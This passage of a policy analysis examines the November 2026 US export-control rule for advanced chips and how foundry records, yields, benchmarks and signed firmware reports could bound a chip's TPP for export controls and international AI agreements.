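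Another request concerned multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Foundries usually make a few hundred dies of each design and often ship them unpackaged. Unpackaged dies cannot use the foundry route, which requires the foundry to do the packaging. The Bureau's explanation contains no exception for small quantities. The association proposed exempting these wafers or letting the foundry attest to the transistor count of each die. As a fallback, it suggested waiving the approved-OSAT requirement for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run.

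The association argued that a die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut it from the wafer, so someone is unlikely to package it into a more powerful chip later. But the number of dies that end up in one package is still open, so this doesn't address the Bureau's concern about split packaging. The quantities aren't trivial either. Six hundred quarter-size H100 dies would have a combined TPP of about 2.4 million, equal to that of 150 H100s, and a customer could book more than one run. A lower ceiling or a cap on repeat orders would be easier to defend.

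The association made a similar request for the test chips that foundries design to check their own processes. Foundries may send these chips to an OSAT for packaging and then get them back. The chips carry much less risk because no customer receives them. The Bureau's explanation makes no exception for them, but a foundry based in Taiwan or a partner country might itself have qualified as an authorised designer under the 2025 criteria.

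In its broadest request, the association asked to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be used for AI training. If HBM was a concern, it was willing to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or equivalent features, such as connections between dies. The exemption could cover some upper-tier chips, since a chip with 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 1,980 at the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors. But that is only an eighth of an H100's TPP, and without fast memory or links, such a chip would be poorly suited to building a large AI system.

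Under the January 2025 rule, the exemption would mainly have reduced paperwork, because a foundry or approved OSAT could already clear any chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors. It would matter much more under the November 2026 rule. Neither the Bureau's summary of that rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes the exemption or any of the association's other requests.

### The rule of November 2026

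A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes both transistor-count routes to some chip designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the Federal Register that the amendments "reduce the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions". They apply to designers in places for which advanced chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of a designer's ultimate parent company also matters, and the change concerns designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

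이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the foundry and packager routes no longer apply if the designer is located or has its ultimate headquarters in a country in US Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia. The same rule covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Designers in any of these categories can use only the designer route.

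Even that route appears to be closed to Chinese designers. The January 2025 criteria exclude any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China from both approved and authorised status. A designer based in Singapore can still apply for approval.

Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor from 2025, illustrates the change. Xiaomi says it has 19 billion transistors on a 109 mm² die made on a 3 nm process. At Rubin's density, the regulatory estimate is about 23 billion. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or approved OSAT that packaged the chip could have overcome the presumption with an attestation. Under the new rule, the presumption remains because Xiaomi is headquartered in China.

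The effects reached manufacturers within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC will halt some orders at 16 nm and below unless the customers obtain US licences, which leaves Chinese designers mostly with 28 nm and 40 nm processes. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung has also paused some deliveries, and a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it reviewed compliance. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips among those at risk.

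Many of these chips are false alarms, but for a different reason than the M1 Ultra. A typical phone processor has fewer than 30 billion transistors and would have passed the count. The test now flags it because of its node and its designer's nationality, and no longer includes the step that separated small chips from large ones.

The Bureau's stated reason is that the government needs oversight of companies headquartered in certain countries that use advanced production capacity elsewhere. It has in mind a scheme in which a Chinese company sets up a front company in Southeast Asia, splits an AI chip into pieces that are each below the transistor limit, and orders them from a foundry in Korea or Taiwan. Every attestation can then be accurate. The foundry reports the right node and area, the OSAT reports the right number of dies, and the chip still ends up in an AI system that the rules were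 meant to prevent.

After the change, the Bureau still seems to accept a low transistor count as sufficient evidence when it has little reason to suspect the designer, but no longer when it has more. The change falls short of an admission that the estimate doesn't work. In January 2025, the Bureau stated that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the threshold, but its summary of the November 2026 rule contains no such finding about 30 billion. The Bureau also kept the two routes for unlisted designers from other countries, which would be odd if it considered the count worthless.

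That is a sensible way to use a proxy known to miss some cases, since only a designer trying to evade the rules will look for them. But it gives up much of the count's appeal, which was that manufacturers could verify it without relying on the customer. A designer based in Singapore or Brazil can now overcome the presumption only by passing the Bureau's vetting and then declaring the chip's TPP.

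## Estimating a range of TPP from production records

A foundry's records can give a range for TPP but not a single figure. The top of the range comes from the best chip anyone has made on the same process node. The bottom is close to zero unless the foundry knows what the dies are for.

### The ceiling and the floor

The simplest upper bound multiplies area by the record for the node:

highest plausible TPP = total die area × highest TPP per mm² achieved on that node

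To apply this to a wafer, the foundry needs the number of dies. A common approximation for a round wafer of diameter d and dies of area A is

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

where the subtraction removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and the GH100's 814 mm², this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies with a total area of 51,300 mm². The 5 nm record belongs to NVIDIA's B300, at about 34 TPP per mm², so the ceiling for the wafer is about 1.7 million TPP. A foundry that had recorded only the number of wafers would have to use the whole 70,700 mm², which raises the ceiling to 2.4 million.

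The table uses the highest values among the chips discussed so far. A foundry with wider knowledge might find higher ones.

| Node | Record chip | TPP per mm² | Ceiling for 51,300 mm² | Wafers to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | Groq's first chip | 8.3 | 420,000 | 28 |
| 7 nm | Tesla D1 | 9.0 | 460,000 | 26 |
| 5 nm | NVIDIA B300 | ≈34 | 1.7 million | 7 |
| 3 nm | NVIDIA Rubin (preliminary) | ≈88 | 4.5 million | 3 |

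The lower bound is zero, because a die may be a network switch or a cache die like those in AMD's MI300X. The same area of Apple's M1 Ultra would provide about 60,000 TPP, roughly a thirtieth of the 5 nm ceiling. Even an accelerator die adds no TPP until someone packages it, which may happen much later. The Institute for Progress reports in *The H20 Problem* that Huawei stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before export controls on them took effect.

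Even with a range this wide, a foundry can rule out a high total for small orders. Five 5 nm wafers, for example, almost certainly hold less than 12 million TPP together, whatever chips are on them. For larger orders, the foundry can conclude only that the total might be high.

### How the ceiling ages

The ceiling is a record rather than a physical limit, so it rises as designs improve. On 5 nm, the H100 reached 19.4 TPP per mm² in 2022, the B200 about 23 in 2024 and the B300 about 34 in 2025. The ceiling for the example wafer therefore rose from 1.0 million to 1.7 million TPP in three years without a new node. That is about 20% a year, but most of the increase came from the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a foundry could add 44% to its ceiling to keep it valid for two more years. However, three chips from one designer are weak evidence for a growth rate, and another change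 of number format could use up the margin at once.

The record is least reliable early in a node's life, when most of the known chips may be for phones and desktops. A 5 nm ceiling taken from the M1 Ultra would have been about 17 times too low for the H100, which came out the same year. Scaling up the previous node's record works better but can still give too low a ceiling. The M1 Ultra has twice as many transistors per square millimetre as the A100, and doubling the 7 nm record gives 18 TPP per square millimetre, which is slightly below the H100 and about half of the B300.

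Old wafers are easier to assess because their masks fixed the circuits, which later designs don't change. But makers publish specifications months after the first wafers are produced, so a foundry should recalculate the ceiling for past production once the products made in that period are on the market.

### Twelve wafers or eighty

For a sense of scale, the November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide more than this amount to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres, which share work and data as a single system, count together, and that the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. The Bureau of Industry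 and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, like those of online shops. US controls previously didn't stop data centres from renting computing power to customers in places where the chips themselves would need a licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Suppose all 63 dies on a GH100 wafer work. If NVIDIA sells them as H20s, they have 63 × 2,368, or about 149,000 TPP. If it sells them as H100s, they have 63 × 15,832, or about 997,000. Reaching the threshold of 12 million TPP takes about 80 wafers of H20s or about 12 wafers of H100s. Foundries usually move wafers in boxes of 25, so one box could hold about twice the threshold or less than a third of it.

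The H20 figure only compares quantities, because the H20 isn't in either tier of 3A090 and so doesn't need this licence.

With the defect density and spare units assumed earlier for the GH100, about 67% of dies are usable, or 42 per wafer. Packaging failures reduce that number further. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026), which models a GPU similar to AMD's MI300X, assumes that only working dies go into packages and that attaching each one succeeds 99% of the time. An H100 package has a processor die and six other blocks of silicon, so at that rate about 93% of packages would succeed (0.99⁷), leaving 39 chips per wafer.

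| Assumption | Chips per wafer | TPP as H20s | TPP as H100s | Wafers for 12 million (H20 / H100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every die works | 63 | 149,000 | 997,000 | 80 / 12 |
| 67% of dies usable | 42 | 99,000 | 665,000 | 121 / 18 |
| The same, with packaging losses | 39 | 92,000 | 617,000 | 130 / 19 |
| Only flawless dies (44%), no packaging losses | 28 | 66,000 | 443,000 | 181 / 27 |

Knowing the yield lowers both ends of the range but doesn't change the ratio between them, because an H100 still has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20. If the yield is unknown and anywhere from 28 to 63 dies might be usable, the range widens to a factor of 15, from 66,000 to 997,000 TPP per wafer.

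Published yields help only if the die area is also known. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports a 70% yield for Intel's newest process. If 70% of 100 mm² dies were flawless, the same defect density would leave only about 5% of 814 mm² dies flawless. If the 70% were for 400 mm² dies instead, 48% of the 814 mm² dies would be flawless.

A designer can also divide a wafer between products. If a share x of the 39 chips become H100s and the rest become H20s, their total TPP is 39 × (2,368 + 13,464x). An even split gives about 355,000.

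### Information that narrows the range

Product identity narrows the range most. The foundry knows from the masks it used that the dies are GH100s, which lowers the ceiling for 63 dies from 1.7 million to about 1.1 million TPP, based on the full die at the H100's clock. The designer knows which product each die will become, and the packager may have the part numbers. Once someone matches a part number to a trustworthy specification, the total for the 39 chips is either 92,000 or 617,000 TPP. But the name on an order can be false, so a foundry can have an exact count of the wafers and still be wrong about whose chips they are. According to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Huawei obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC through Bitmain, its affiliate Sophgo and other Chinese design firms.

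Whoever runs the tester has the fuse settings, but the designer has the key to decode them and find the number of enabled units. If the fuses leave 78 units on and the foundry assumes that each runs at the H100's rate, it would estimate up to 365,000 TPP for 39 chips. If the chips are H20s, the true figure is 92,000, and the foundry could detect the difference from the fuses only if NVIDIA also used them to slow the units. A dishonest designer could supply a false key, but an inspector could catch this by counting active units on a few finished chips, as Wang and colleagues did with the H20.

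Test records show how many dies work and can also contain clock speeds. The test company holds them, usually on the designer's behalf. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) gives a small public example, a 130 nm chip for a particle detector. The team sorted every die as fully functional, usable with minor faults, or failed. From experience with similar chips, it had expected at least 90% to be fully functional, but the result was 85.88%. Another 4% had minor faults, and the team kept them for laboratory work and as a reserve. The forecast was only slightly wrong about the yield, but it couldn't have shown which dies went into reserve.

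That team had no reason to mislead anyone about its results. An AI chip designer trying to stay under a limit could write a test program that never runs the chip at full speed, or that gives fast and slow chips the same code. The test company's records would then be accurate but would not show how fast each chip can run.

The designer's public datasheet settles the legal TPP directly, since the rule accepts the rate that the maker advertises. But the datasheet may understate what the chip can do, either because the figure is false or because it reflects a limit that someone can later remove. Production records are poor at catching this. A foundry can reject a declared TPP above the ceiling it estimates from them, but a company evading the rules would declare too little, and the estimate's lower bound of zero is consistent with any low figure. Rules on AI training have a similar weakness.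 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

Benchmarks on sampled units can raise the lower bound on TPP above zero. If a chip completes 260 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, its peak rate is at least that high, so its TPP is at least 2,080. Anyone with a finished chip and suitable software can run the test, including the US laboratories that check chips bound for China. A low power cap, the wrong number format or restrictive firmware can each lower the result, so the chip's actual TPP may be higher.

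How the sample is chosen also matters. If 5% of the chips in a large batch are faster than declared, an inspector who tests 59 chips picked at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of the faster chips (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). This calculation does not apply if the exporter picks the chips.

Signed firmware reports could show how a chip is set up after installation. The chip would list its firmware version, enabled units and clock limits, and sign the list with a secret key stored inside it. The data centre operator would collect the reports, and the designer would provide the means to check the signatures. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake signed reports of its location, and the same would be true of reports on clock speed. A chip that is switched off sends no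 report, so an inspector also needs a list of the chips that should be reporting.

Chips could also record how many operations they have done. Dividing that count by the running time would give another lower bound on the peak rate. Ansari notes that H100s already have such counters, but considers them the weakest design against a determined adversary because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

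Trusting a signed report also means trusting the circuit that produces it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip layout against its design code as an open research challenge. A foundry has the exact layout without scanning, so this is one check where its records would be a real advantage, if the designer also handed over the code.

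### What an agreement could count

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit or monitor AI chips worldwide, and these need a unit for their limits and registers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of where chips are and six track production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation technically sufficient for now, because so few companies can make one. They leave legal and commercial obstacles aside.

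Tracking of this kind avoids much of the difficulty of estimating TPP at the foundry, because inspectors can follow each die and see what it becomes instead of having to predict it. They still have to decide what to count along the way.

Dies are the natural unit inside a chip factory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting factories to confirm that they make no more than a set number of chips, or only authorised designs. Counting dies also includes unpackaged stockpiles. But designers can choose how many dies to put in each package. A limit of 1,000 processor dies would allow 1,000 H100s totalling 15.8 million TPP, 500 B300s totalling 27 million, or 125 MI355Xs totalling 7.6 million, counting only the MI355X's compute dies. A die limit therefore needs a list of approved designs, each with its own TPP value.

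Splitting a chip into smaller pieces does not reduce the total wafer area, which foundries measure precisely. Wafer area also corresponds to a scarce resource. IFP argues that the H200 competes with leading US AI chips for at least one of advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. But area quickly goes out of date as a measure of TPP. The dies of 758 H100s measure about 617,000 mm² and provide 12 million TPP, while the same area of B300 dies provides about 21 million. An area limit would also count phone chips in full unless inspectors could exclude them, which would again require identifying designs.

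Packages are the easiest unit to track after manufacture because companies sell and install them, and they can carry serial numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, with random audits from factories to data centres. For chips already in use, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chip makers' records and government registries.

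Outsiders don't currently know even the number of packages precisely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses public reports to put total AI chip production until 2025 at 9.6 to 13.1 million. Using newer data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million of which have a known owner. They expect that much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A million packages would have 2.4 billion TPP if they were all H20s, or 54 billion if they were all B300s.

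Declared TPP is the closest measure of what most of these agreements aim to limit, and inspectors can sum it across different products. The US nearly did this on a large scale under the AI Diffusion Rule, the unenforced companion to the January 2025 foundry rule. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, the TPP in an approved licence would generally have counted against the destination country's allocation.

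*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also builds its draft treaty around TPP. The treaty would require monitoring of any group of connected chips with more than 253,184 TPP, the total for 16 H100s. That is about a forty-seventh of the November threshold. One fully working wafer would yield about four times as many H100s. The draft defines an H100-equivalent both as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and as a TPP of 15,824. These definitions agree for the H100 but not for newer chips. Based on its preliminary specifications, NVIDIA's Rubin would count as four H100-equivalents under the 16-bit definition and almost nine under TPP.

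TPP is still more precise than a limit in plain operations per second. The lowest such limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10¹⁷, which is the performance of about 101 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only 51 in 8-bit. An agreement that used this limit would have to specify the number format.

The main objection to declared TPP is that it requires trusting the designer and misses other things that make a chip useful. Scher and colleagues partly address the second problem with a separate memory limit of 1,280 GB. A group of 106 H20s would stay under their TPP limit, but just 14 H20s, at 96 GB each, would exceed the memory limit.

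Using several units together would make false declarations harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of production volumes, technical specifications and sales records, and Scher and colleagues would register chips by type, quantity and, where available, serial number. Inspectors could then compare the number of dies made with the number of packages sold, much as nuclear inspectors compare the material entering and leaving a plant. They would use declared TPP only for the final conversion.

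Eighteen GH100 wafers contain 1,134 dies. With the yields assumed above, 756 of these pass the wafer test and 702 become working packages. If all 702 are H100s, the declared total is 11.1 million TPP. The other 54 good dies are expected to have failed in packaging. If nobody can show the failed parts, they could add as much as 930,000 TPP at the full die's rate, which would bring the total to just over 12 million. The draft treaty would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. At a foundry, the same principle would extend to the 378 dies that failed the wafer test, since some might still be good enough for a less demanding buyer.
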